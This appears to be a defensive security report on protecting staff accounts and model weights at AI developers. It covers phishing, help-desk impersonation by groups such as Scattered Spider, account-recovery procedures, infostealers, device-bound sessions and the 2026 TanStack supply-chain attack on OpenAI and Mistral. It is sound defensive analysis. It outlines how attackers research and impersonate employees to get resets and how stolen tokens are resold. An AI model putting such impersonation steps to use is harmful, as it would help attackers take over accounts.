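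Device code phishing has spread quickly. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) traced one group's attacks on governments, charities and companies back to August 2024. Mitchell's *Proofpoint warns of surge in Microsoft device code phishing* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Proofpoint was seeing both criminals and state-aligned groups use the method.

The security company Push Security has published the largest growth figures. Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) cites its finding of a 15-fold increase in attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year, and ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) cites a rise of about 37.5 times in the number of phishing pages. Such multiples can come from a very small starting number. A Microsoft advisory, summarised in Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA*, gives a more useful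 figure: one campaign had affected at least 340 organisations in five countries by early April.

*Revisiting sound guidance* (Walton, 2026) recommends turning off device-code sign-in wherever it isn't strictly necessary and limiting exceptions to specific approved devices. An AI developer may find this awkward, since researchers often work on remote machines that have no browser, and some of their tools use device codes for that reason. The company would have to give them another way to sign in before turning off device codes.

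A malicious connected app leads to much the same result. The attacker registers an app with a plausible name and asks Ruth to authorise it, which she does while signed in to her real account. Administrators can prevent this by requiring their approval before staff connect a new app. Security keys also don't stop a thief who copies a session token after sign-in, or a caller who persuades the help desk to reset the account.

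### The last two per cent

Suppose an AI developer has 3,000 staff, and 98% of them can sign in only with a security key. A relay-phishing lure reaches everyone and deceives 2% of them, or 60 people on average. Keys protect 98% of those 60, leaving 1.2 accounts exposed on average.

Each of the 60 employees who can sign in without a key has a 98% chance of not falling for the lure. If they act independently, the chance that none of them falls for it is 0.98 to the 60th power, or about 30%. So a company with 98% coverage has about a 70% chance of losing at least one account to a single lure.

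| Staff who can sign in without a key | Average exposed accounts per lure | Chance of at least one, after one lure | Chance of at least one, after ten lures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (10%) | 6 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60 (2%) | 1.2 | 70% | Over 99% |
| 15 (0.5%) | 0.3 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0.06 | 6% | 45% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 2% rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. At Cloudflare, three of at least 76 recipients entered their passwords, a rate of at most 4%. The assumption that people respond independently is more doubtful. If the exceptions are similar people, such as contractors at one firm, they will tend to respond to a lure in the same way, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one exposure for the same average. But an attacker who knows who the exceptions are can tailor a lure to them, which would raise both the average and the chance of at least one exposure.

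A company could try to lower the 2% by training its staff. The best evidence comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, and sent them simulated phishing emails once a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a lesson on avoiding phishing, or only an error page if they were in the control group.

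On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The lure mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, and one about vacation policy got 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently someone had completed the annual security course and how likely they were to click.

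Part of the explanation is that few people took in the lessons. Only those who clicked received one, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial also measured clicks, and not everyone who clicks enters a password. Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation, which found no benefit from this kind of training.

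In the San Diego control group, the click rate averaged about 14% across the ten lures, so training removed roughly an eighth of the clicks. If it also removed an eighth of the successful deceptions in the example, the average number of exposed accounts would fall from 1.2 to 1.05, and the chance of at least one from 70% to 65%. Moving half of the 60 exceptions to security keys instead would lower that chance to 45%. Training people to report suspicious messages may still be worthwhile, as Cloudflare's quick warnings suggest, but it can't replace security keys.

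At an assumed $50 each, two keys for each of the 3,000 employees would cost $300,000, less than half a per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Lost working time and old software are harder problems than the price. When Google asked users of two-step login for their security key, they completed 67% of the requests, compared with 82% for texted codes. Almost everyone who tried the key succeeded, so most of the uncompleted requests came from users who skipped the request or gave up, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them.

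Employees who need a key every day will probably carry it more reliably than Google's users did. But if even 1% of the 3,000 forget it on a given morning, 30 people can't work. Letting them use a texted code for the day creates 30 exceptions to the key requirement. A second registered key, or a passkey on the work laptop, lets most of them sign in without a weaker method. The few who have lost all their keys and passkeys need a careful identity check, which takes staff time.

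A company can protect old software with a gateway that requires a security key before letting the user through, as Cloudflare did with its own product. Where that isn't possible, the company should decide whether to replace the software or accept the risk based on what the account can open. An exception for the canteen booking system matters little if its password works nowhere else. The research cluster and weight storage can refuse any session that didn't begin with a security key, even if other company systems allow them.

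An AI developer that reports 98% security-key coverage may mean only that 98% of its staff own a key, and many of them might still be able to sign in with a one-time code. A more useful figure is the number of accounts, including those of contractors and administrators, that still accept a weaker method. The company can get this number from its sign-in settings, then check it by reviewing a month of login records and trying each weaker method on a test account.

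## Guarding the help desk and account recovery

In many companies, an employee who has lost every security key and passkey proves who she is by calling the help desk. If the help desk agent believes her, the agent resets her password and lets her register a new key. An impostor who convinces the agent gets the same help without needing any of her credentials, so an account can be hijacked even at a company that requires security keys everywhere.

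### How Scattered Spider gets accounts reset

Scattered Spider, a criminal group that extorts large companies, is the best-known user of this method. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, last updated in July 2025, describes the usual sequence. The group first uses social media, business websites and leaked databases to work out who does what at a company. It then makes calls just to learn what the help desk asks for before a reset. Next, it calls the desk and employees to collect those details about one person. Finally, a caller poses as that person and asks the desk to reset the password or move MFA to a new device.

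Once inside, the intruders register their own device to keep access. They look for stored passwords, instructions for the virtual private network, and source code. They also read chat and email to see whether anyone has noticed them, and they often join the calls where the security team plans its response. Ruth's account would give them the chat and the research code, but not the checkpoints.

The group differs from state attackers mainly in what it wants and how long it can stay quiet. It makes money by threatening to publish or encrypt data, so the victim eventually hears from it. According to the FBI and CISA, it often runs thousands of database queries as soon as it finds a large data store. A state that wants a developer's research could use the same method but has no reason to announce itself. Mandiant's espionage cases show that such an intrusion may go unnoticed for months, and the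 developer might never discover it. RAND puts crime syndicates in OC3, below the leading state groups, but this method needs only a phone call, which doesn't require a state's resources.

### What the desks checked

The most detailed public account of a help-desk failure comes from a lawsuit Clorox filed in July 2025 against its IT contractor, Cognizant, over an attack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out the allegations. Clorox's rules required agents to send callers to a self-service verification tool or, if the tool was down, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox says the agent asked for neither. In several calls on one day, the agent allegedly reset an employee's passwords and MFA, changed the phone number that received the employee's texted codes, and skipped the required emails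 telling the employee and the manager about the reset.

The intruder used the first account to learn about the company, then got the help desk to reset a privileged account belonging to someone in IT security. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline. It puts the damage at $380 million.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it "reasonably performed", and that it didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) also quotes Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case. She said the lawsuit included only partial transcripts and a fair judgement would need the full ones, but that handing over access to anyone who asks would be negligence. Clorox's own rules look weak too. Scattered Spider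 collects details like usernames and managers' names before it asks for a reset, so an agent who followed the fallback rule might still have been fooled.

In April 2025, intruders got an account reset at the Co-op, a British retailer. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, told a parliamentary committee that they impersonated a colleague and correctly answered several security questions. They began misusing the account about an hour after the reset. Automatic alerts went off within minutes, and the Co-op stopped the intruders from deploying ransomware, but they copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

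Intruders had breached Marks and Spencer (M&S), another British retailer, a week earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, gave evidence at the same hearing of Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee, published as *UK economic security* (2025). He said the intruders got in on April 17 through "sophisticated impersonation", partly by way of a third party, and that M&S noticed on April 19. He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

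Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract following spring cyber attack* says the intruders reportedly posed as senior executives to manipulate password resets. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the M&S service desk, said none of its "systems or users were compromised", according to TechRadar's *Mystery of M&S hack deepens as TCS claims none of its systems*. That could be true even if one of its agents had reset an M&S account for an impostor. M&S has since moved the service desk to another provider. It says the tender began in January, before the attack, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Tata Consultancy Services Refutes Losing M&S Contract After Cyber-Attack* reports that TCS also denies the move was connected to the attack.

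The 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts is more famous but less informative. The popular story that one short call to the help desk was enough to get in came from online posts attributed to the attackers, not from MGM.

| Company | What the desk checked | What followed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Not established | Ransomware attack | Online posts attributed to the attackers, for the phone call |
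| Clorox, 2023 | Nothing, allegedly | Second, privileged account taken; $380 million claimed | Clorox's lawsuit; Cognizant disputes responsibility |
| M&S, April 2025 | Not published | Two days unnoticed; £300 million estimate | M&S chairman |
| Co-op, April 2025 | Security questions, answered correctly | Member data copied; ransomware stopped | Co-op executive, to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee |

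### Voice phishing in 2026

In many of the calls reported in 2026, the attacker instead poses as the help desk and calls an employee. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in January, callers claiming to be IT staff told employees that their MFA settings needed updating and sent them to fake login pages. The callers then registered their own devices for MFA. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) links these attacks to extortion under the name ShinyHunters. Google Cloud reports similar calls by a group it tracks as UNC6671 and describes them as relay phishing carried out while the victim is on the phone. Some of that group's fake pages are presented as passkey enrolment pages, so a developer moving its staff to passkeys should tell them in advance how the real enrolment works.

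The calls continued all year. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarised an August report from Google, which found that UNC6671 had used several brand names and had moved on to technology companies, among others, in June. Wallets linked to the group held bitcoin that was worth about $10.7 million when it was paid. In September, *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) described calls aimed at executives. *Fake IT calls are talking staff past MFA. Passkeys stop them*, by fromIT, which sells security services, reported another new group in late November.

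Arrests haven't ended the method. SecurityWeek reported in its coverage of the Clorox lawsuit that police had arrested several alleged members of Scattered Spider over the previous year. But other groups can make the same calls, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has seen a marked shift towards voice phishing and abuse of help desks since mid-2025.

There is little evidence so far that these callers need cloned voices. In 2026 a hacker stole the data of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, after calling a customer support agent and capturing the agent's login on a phishing page. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Whittaker (2026) reports in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that Dutch police later released a reconstruction with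 the hacker's real voice, hoping that someone would recognise it.

The published accounts of the Clorox, Co-op and M&S attacks don't mention cloned voices either. An agent at a large help desk has usually never heard the employee speak, so an impostor gains little from imitating the employee's voice. Cloning would matter more if the desk asked a manager to recognise the caller by ear, but a recovery procedure shouldn't rely on that check.

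There appears to be no public report of an intrusion at an AI developer that began with a help-desk reset or a call of this kind. SecurityWeek's *ShinyHunters-Branded Extortion Activity Expands, Escalates* reports that attackers had prepared fake sites for more than 100 organisations. It names software companies such as Atlassian and Canva among them, but no leading AI developer. There is no public evidence that the unexplained 2023 breach at OpenAI started with a phone call, though it could have.

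### What NIST requires

The volume on authentication in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), SP 800-63B-4, has detailed rules for account recovery. NIST writes them for US government services, but a private company can adopt them. For an account at the middle level of assurance, the user must do one of three things:

- present two recovery codes obtained in different ways, such as one she saved in advance and one sent to an address on file or to a trusted contact
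- present one recovery code and use a remaining single factor, such as her password
- repeat the identity check she passed when she got the account

An account at the highest level, which requires a key that nobody can copy off its device, usually has the same recovery rules. The rules are stricter only if the user proved her identity in person under NIST's most demanding procedure. In that case, the organisation must compare her with the biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, that it took during that procedure.

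For most accounts, NIST's recovery rules are weaker than its sign-in rules. If Ruth's account has a password as well as a hardware key, someone could recover it under NIST's minimum with the password and a texted code. A phisher who has taken over her phone number could have both. An AI developer that meets NIST's requirements would still need to prohibit texted codes for recovery.

NIST requires organisations to notify the account holder of every recovery and explain what to do if she didn't ask for it. They must support at least two addresses for these notices, and for accounts at the highest level they must also send the notice by post. NIST does not require a call-back, a manager's approval or a waiting period. It allows recovery through a conversation with an agent as an additional method if the organisation analyses the risk and documents the method.

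### A recovery procedure for an AI developer

Account recovery is safest when it doesn't involve the help desk. An employee who loses a key can use a spare to register a replacement herself, and NIST advises organisations to encourage users to keep at least two means of signing in. Help desk staff can then spend more time on the few people who have lost every means of signing in.

When such a call comes in, the agent should hang up and **call back on the number in the personnel records**. This defeats a caller who fakes the number on the agent's screen, which is easy to do. Likewise, an employee who gets a call from "IT" can hang up and call the desk. But Ruth may be calling because she has lost her phone, and an intruder may have taken over her number, so a call-back alone should never be enough for a reset. Nor should the desk change the number on file during the same request, as Cognizant's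 agent allegedly did.

The desk should then get **approval from the employee's manager**. An impostor may know the manager's name, so the agent has to call the manager, who contacts Ruth separately before agreeing. A chat message from the manager isn't enough, because Scattered Spider uses victims' internal chat to deceive their colleagues. The manager knows whether Ruth is travelling or has just lost her bag. But managers are sometimes asleep or on leave, and a busy one may approve everything. Each team needs a named deputy, and executives need someone outside their chain of command who can refuse them, given the reports about M&S.

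The third step is a **live identity check**, preferably in person. At an office, a security officer can compare Ruth's face with her staff photo and hand her a new key. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, notes that physical checks are open to fraud but much harder to attack at scale than online ones. Remote employees are harder to check. A video call with an identity document is quick, but software can alter a face as well as a voice, and an agent may not be able to spot a forged document on a screen. The developer could instead have a colleague who lives nearby meet the employee, or post a new key to her home address and activate it after a video check. Both are slow, and the second is safe only if nobody has recently changed the address on file.

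After the checks, a **delay and a notice** give the real employee a chance to object. The system should automatically notify the employee's phone, personal email and manager, because an agent can forget to. A message sent only to the work mailbox may reach only the intruder. At the Co-op, about an hour passed between the reset and the first misuse. A one-day delay would have given the employee that long to see a notice before the intruders could use the account.

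Delaying account recovery loses little work on average, but the loss falls on a few people. Suppose 1% of a developer's 3,000 staff need a full recovery each month and each waits one working day. The company loses 30 of about 63,000 working days that month, or 0.05%. The delay can do more harm when an engineer is locked out while a training run is failing, so the company may want to waive it for people who pass the check in person. It should not waive the delay because a caller says the matter is urgent, since an impostor will also claim urgency.

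For the first few days, the recovered account should have **restricted access**. The system ends all old sessions and lets Ruth use email and her calendar, but she can't open the secrets store or the code repositories, register more devices, or vouch for anyone else's recovery. This limits the damage if every earlier check failed, and it would have made it harder for the Clorox intruder to use one account to prepare for taking the next. But a patient intruder can wait for the restrictions to end, and a researcher can't do much work without access to code. Three days might be a reasonable compromise, or less if the identity check was in person.

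**Staff who can reach weights** need stricter rules. The ordinary help desk should be technically unable to reset their accounts. Two members of a small identity team should carry out each reset together, in person, and the reset should cancel any grant to read weights so that the employee has to apply again. The same rules should cover administrators who can reset other people's accounts, because anyone who controls an administrator's account can bypass the procedure.

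The main objection to these rules is that they can fail in an emergency. If the only two people who can restore a storage administrator's access are on another continent, an outage may last until they arrive. Keeping spare keys at each office, in a safe that only two people together can open, reduces that risk. A remote employee might have to fly in to regain access, but a $2,000 trip seems cheap next to the cost of training a model. If the company finds the trip unreasonable, it could ask whether that employee needs access to the weights.

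### Outsourced desks and testing

The FBI and CISA warn that Scattered Spider targets contracted help desks as well as the companies themselves. A contractor's agents may serve several clients and know none of the employees, and a contract that rewards short calls encourages them to skip checks. An in-house desk is less prone to these problems, but it costs more to staff around the clock and its agents can be deceived too. Who employs the agents probably matters less than whether they can skip a step. Clorox says it gave Cognizant written rules and held weekly meetings, but the agents still ignored the rules. An agent who wants to be helpful can't make an exception if the reset tool stays locked until the call-back, the manager's approval and the identity check are all on record.

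The FBI and CISA recommend testing defences against the techniques in their advisory, but don't set out a procedure for verifying callers. A developer can hire testers to call the help desk posing as employees, using only details an outsider could find. The tests should cover night shifts and every contractor's site, and some testers should pose as executives. Testers should stop once an agent agrees to a reset. The company should treat that as a fault in the procedure and not punish the agent, because punishment will teach agents to hide their mistakes.

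A few successful tests don't show that a help desk is secure. If the desk refuses resets on all 20 test calls, its true rate of granting them could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 60 straight refusals, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Even at 5%, an attacker who calls ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one reset, if each call is independent. The desk should therefore log refused requests and freeze recovery for an account after the first suspicious one, so that the next agent knows about earlier attempts. Testing also doesn't guarantee that the desk will stop a real attack. The Co-op had paid outsiders to simulate attacks, and the impostor still got the reset.

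The developer should record these figures each month, separately for each site and contractor:

- resets of passwords, MFA devices and phone numbers, and the share for which the log shows every required step
- the share of test calls that led to a reset, with the number of calls
- exceptions, who approved them and why
- resets that an employee reported as fraudulent, and the time until the desk reversed them
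- hours that genuine employees spent locked out
- accounts with access to weights that a single agent could reset, which should be zero

Developers should track the lockout figure alongside the others because a procedure that keeps people from working for days will lead to more exceptions. If lockouts and exceptions both rise, a developer should hand out more spare keys before relaxing any checks.

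## Protecting sessions and secrets on staff computers

Security keys and a careful help desk protect the step where Ruth proves who she is, but not the session tokens and keys that her laptop holds afterwards. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that malware can copy the tokens already in the browser or wait for the user to sign in somewhere new. They conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system.

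### What malware can copy from a laptop

| Item on Ruth's laptop | What a copy opens | How long a copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service's session token | New sessions at most services she uses | At most 24 hours |
| Chat service's session token | Her messages and channels | Depends on the service's settings |
| Saved passwords | Any account that accepts a password alone | Until she changes them |
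| Repository key | All research code | Until its end date or rotation |
| Cloud storage key | Whatever storage she can read | Until its end date or rotation |
| Coding agent's settings | The agent's model account and the services she connected to it | Possibly months, if they include refresh tokens |

Developers' machines often hold other valuable credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages* lists keys for publishing software packages and access to automated build systems. An intruder can use these to put malware into software that other companies install.

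Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that a stolen session token can be far more powerful than a stolen password. However, a password usually works for longer.

### How stolen credentials reach an intruder

An infostealer typically sends everything it finds on a computer to its operator as one bundle, which criminals call a log. The operator can use the log or sell it. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes bundling and selling stolen access as part of a well-established pattern. A buyer can search a collection of logs for one company's login addresses, so the person who breaks into an AI developer may not be the person who infected the computer.

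Reselling stolen credentials takes time, so a session token may expire before anyone buys it, while a password or access key may still work years later. Two well-documented cases, neither at an AI developer, show the difference.

On December 16, 2022, malware infected the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies. The company's antivirus software missed the malware, which copied a single sign-on session that the engineer had started with a second factor. The intruder then used that session from another location. Because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, the intruder could also get into some of those systems.

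The intruder explored the systems on December 19 and copied customers' keys and tokens on December 22. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took encryption keys from the memory of a running program. A customer's report on December 29 prompted the investigation, and CircleCI cut off the engineer's account on January 4, 2023, 19 days after the infection. Fewer than five customers had reported break-ins at other services by the time CircleCI published its incident report, though the company said it had no way of knowing whether the intruder had used the keys.

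In 2024, an extortion group signed in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations received warnings of possible exposure. Mandiant traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials, which came mainly from infostealers on computers that Snowflake didn't own. Some of these computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal purposes, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*.

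The affected customers had not turned on MFA, so the attackers needed only a password to log in. According to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, some of the credentials had been in infostealer logs since November 2020 and still worked. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had "prior credential exposure". In principle, most of these customers could have found the leaked passwords and changed them before the attack.

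Security keys would have made the stolen Snowflake passwords useless, but they would not have stopped the intruder at CircleCI, who stole a live session. Changing passwords every month would not have prevented that theft either.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI and Mistral

In May 2026, credential-stealing malware reached two AI developers through software packages, ready-made code that programmers build on. The attack began with TanStack, a popular collection of free tools for building websites. Attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within six minutes on May 11, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to the criminal group TeamPCP and counts more than 170 compromised packages that day, from several projects.

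GitLab explains that the attackers took an identity token from the memory of TanStack's automated build system and published the malware under TanStack's identity. They didn't need a programmer's password. GDS K S points out in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the packages also carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of where and how a build system produced the software. A company that checked only those records would have accepted the malware.

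Two days later, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had affected two employees' devices and got into some of the code repositories those employees could read. It took "only limited credential material" from the repositories, and no other code or information. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the credentials or reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

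The repositories also contained signing certificates, which let a computer verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps. It also ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm.

OpenAI has an interest in describing the damage as small, and its statement doesn't include the outside firm's findings. But the statement does include unflattering details. After an attack in late March through another software library, Axios (unrelated to the news site), OpenAI had been rolling out a setting that holds back newly released packages. The two devices didn't yet have the setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

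The attackers published poisoned versions of the packages that customers use to connect to models from Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral (2026) reports that it found one affected developer device and no impact on its wider infrastructure. The two sets of packages were each online for about three hours. One set didn't work because a file was missing, but the other ran on Linux machines and collected credentials.

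Days later, TeamPCP offered what it described as Mistral's internal code for $25,000. The post advertised about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes of files, for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The number of repositories comes from the sellers, though TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* treats the theft of all 450 as a fact. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the post included no samples or technical proof, although the repository names looked plausible.

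Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code. It said the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were not affected. A breach of the code system is compatible with the single infected device, since one developer may be able to read hundreds of repositories. Mistral and the sellers agree that someone got into a code system but disagree about how important the code is.

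Even if the sellers' description is accurate, the archive is too small to contain a large model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes. Training code could still be valuable, because it may reveal the kind of research insights that RAND now treats as a separate target.

Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The FBI says the group's code potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. Three weeks after the arrests, a new forum post offered Mistral's source code. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company denied any intrusion. The code looked a lot like May's leak, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*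 (Amir, 2026). If it was the same code, that would fit Mistral's denial of a second breach, but it would also mean that material from the first was still circulating.

### Coding agents and fake AI tools

Coding agents give this kind of malware more secrets to find. The TanStack campaign's malware looked for GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which open remote machines) and data from developers' working environments. Agents often read their own keys from the same files and settings that hold these secrets. The poisoned Mistral package also had a good chance of running where a key for an AI service was available, because programs use the genuine package to call Mistral's models.

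A coding agent can also bring in the malware. If Ruth asks her agent to repair a broken program, it may install a new package without her checking it, and anything in that package then runs with her permissions. An agent that works in an isolated environment, with short-lived keys for one project, exposes much less. However, it stops more often to ask for access, and that project's keys are still at risk.

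Other attackers imitate AI tools. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) describes fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides that steal company credentials and browser sessions. The findings cover 1,258 submissions to ANY.RUN, which operates isolated machines for testing suspicious files. This figure counts tests, so it doesn't show how many companies lost credentials. In May, ForkLog reported a similar trick in which a fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer.

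AI researchers try new tools constantly, so a ban on unfamiliar downloads would be hard to enforce. A company catalogue with approved copies of popular tools is more practical, provided that the company adds new ones within a day or two. Otherwise, people will go back to searching the web.

### Shorter sessions and repeated checks

The simplest way to limit the damage from a stolen session is to make sessions expire sooner. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in a 24-hour session, the token works for another 12 hours on average. With a four-hour session, the average falls to two hours, which is often too short for a thief who needs time to find a buyer.

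If the shorter session makes each of a developer's 3,000 employees sign in two more times a day, at 15 seconds each time, the company loses 25 working hours a day, or about 0.1% of the total. The interruptions may hurt productivity more than the lost time does. The developer also has to shorten sessions separately at the chat service and elsewhere.

Short sessions do little against malware that stays on the laptop and copies each new token. The intruder at CircleCI was active three and six days after the infection, so a 24-hour limit might not have helped. An attacker using automated tools can also copy a lot of code in two hours.

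After the breach, CircleCI required extra authentication from the few employees who kept production access. Ruth's employer could likewise ask her to touch her security key again before she creates an access key or uses a grant to read weights. The check adds a few seconds to actions she rarely takes, and a thief with only a copied token can't pass it. But malware on her laptop could wait until she passes the check and then use the access she has opened.

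### Sessions that work on only one device

Device Bound Session Credentials, a draft web standard that Google designed with Microsoft, ties the session to the computer where it started. It relies on a security chip in the laptop and works much like a security key:

1. Ruth signs in to a service, which offers to bind the session.
2. The chip in her laptop creates two linked numbers. The private one never leaves the chip, and the browser sends the public one to the service.
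3. The service gives her browser a session cookie that expires soon, perhaps after ten minutes.
4. To renew the cookie, the browser has to answer a challenge from the service. The chip signs the challenge with the private number.
5. The service checks the signature with the public number and sends a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it for the few minutes before it expires, but can't renew it without the chip. Ruth doesn't have to do anything, since the browser handles the exchange in the background.

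Ackerman and colleagues report that Google has seen a significant reduction in theft of protected sessions, but they give no figure. The best public data on coverage come from Report URI, a website security service that began offering bound sessions at every login on September 1, 2026. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). The work took just under four months. Helme notes that his users are mostly security professionals and developers, so other services may see a different share.

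Support for the Device Bound Session Credentials standard is still limited. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting platform Vercel, as saying in November that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it. Vercel was introducing it slowly, partly because connected apps needed special handling. The standard is still a draft, and *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) describes the server software for it in Microsoft's .NET 11 as experimental.

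| Where Ruth might use a session or token | Support for binding in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google account, Chrome on Windows | On by default since May |
| Other services, Chrome on Windows or Mac | Only where the service has added it |
| Other browsers, or Chrome on Linux | None; Vercel is working on a less secure substitute for other browsers |
| Services behind single sign-on | In April, Google was still developing a way to bind them all to the same device |
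| Command-line tools | Need a separate technology; Vercel is working on it for its own tool |

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) describes the default for Google accounts and the binding events that administrators can see in their logs. A developer should check those logs, because the standard lets a browser without suitable hardware fall back to an ordinary session. The developer could refuse unbound sessions for its most sensitive services, but researchers who use Linux or an unsupported browser would then need a different machine or browser to reach them.

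Binding also doesn't stop malware that remains on Ruth's laptop from sending requests from the laptop itself, where the chip will keep renewing the session. But it does force the intruder to work through her machine, which gives the company a better chance of detecting the intrusion through its monitoring.

Relay phishing can also defeat device binding, because the attacker's machine completes the sign-in and the service may bind the session to that machine. Device binding therefore supplements security keys rather than replacing them.

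### Managed laptops and delayed updates

A company can refuse sign-ins from any computer it doesn't manage. It can then require monitoring software, quick updates and approved browser extensions on every machine that opens its services. This would have addressed the Snowflake thefts from contractors' own computers if those customers had also blocked logins from unmanaged machines. Equipping 300 contractors with $1,500 laptops would cost a developer $450,000.

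Researchers lose some freedom to install software and can't check work chat from a home computer. They also have to stop saving work passwords in a personal browser account, because the account may copy them to a home computer that the company doesn't monitor.

Managing staff computers doesn't keep all malware out. CircleCI's antivirus software missed the infection, and the two infected devices at OpenAI were part of its corporate environment. A device check at sign-in doesn't stop an attacker from using a token stolen from the laptop afterwards, unless the service checks the device again on later requests.

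A simple defence against poisoned packages is to set package tools to ignore any version less than, say, seven days old. Mistral's poisoned packages were online for about three hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept them off a laptop. A company can also pin packages, which means listing the exact versions a project uses so that a new release doesn't get installed unnoticed.

Even if everyone waits to install new releases, security companies can still discover malware in them, because they scan releases without waiting for victims. Tom's Hardware reports that one such company, Aikido, raised the alarm about TanStack on the day of the attack and about Mistral's packages hours later.

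When a new version fixes a serious flaw, the delay leaves the company exposed for another week. The company therefore needs someone who can approve urgent fixes the same day, and researchers will also want exceptions for new AI libraries. Pinning adds work, because someone has to review and update the list.

Neither measure helps if malware stays hidden longer than the delay, or if the pinned version is already malicious. They also don't cover other kinds of software. Hackread reported in May that TeamPCP had stolen 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub through a malicious code-editor extension. A developer should apply the same delay to editor extensions where the editor allows it, and to anything its coding agents install.

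### Moving secrets and sensitive work off the laptop

Malware can't copy a permanent key from a computer that doesn't store one. Instead of keeping a permanent repository key in a file, Ruth could sign in each morning and receive a key that lasts eight hours. If a thief bought her log the next day, the key in it would have expired. CircleCI similarly advises its customers to use short-lived tokens instead of storing long-lived credentials.

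This takes engineering work, because many older tools can only read a fixed key from a file. It also makes working offline harder. Researchers come to depend on the service that issues the keys, and nobody can fetch code while it is down.

Short-lived keys can still be stolen while a program is using them. The TanStack attackers took a token from a build system's memory, and CircleCI's intruder took encryption keys the same way. In OpenAI's case, the two employees' devices could reach repositories that contained credentials and signing certificates. Clearing secrets from the laptops alone would not have protected these, so the company has to clear them from the repositories as well.

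For the most sensitive work, a developer can provide **a separate machine**. An engineer who administers the weight storage would have one laptop for email, web browsing and experiments, and another that connects only to the administration system. The second laptop would have no chat or coding agent, and only packages that the security team has reviewed. An infostealer on the first laptop would find no weight-storage session to copy.

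Giving 100 people second laptops at $2,000 each costs $200,000, and maintaining the laptops takes time. The daily inconvenience is probably a bigger problem. People have to carry two machines, can't paste an error message from one into a chat on the other, and will be tempted to move files across on a memory stick, which could also transfer malware.

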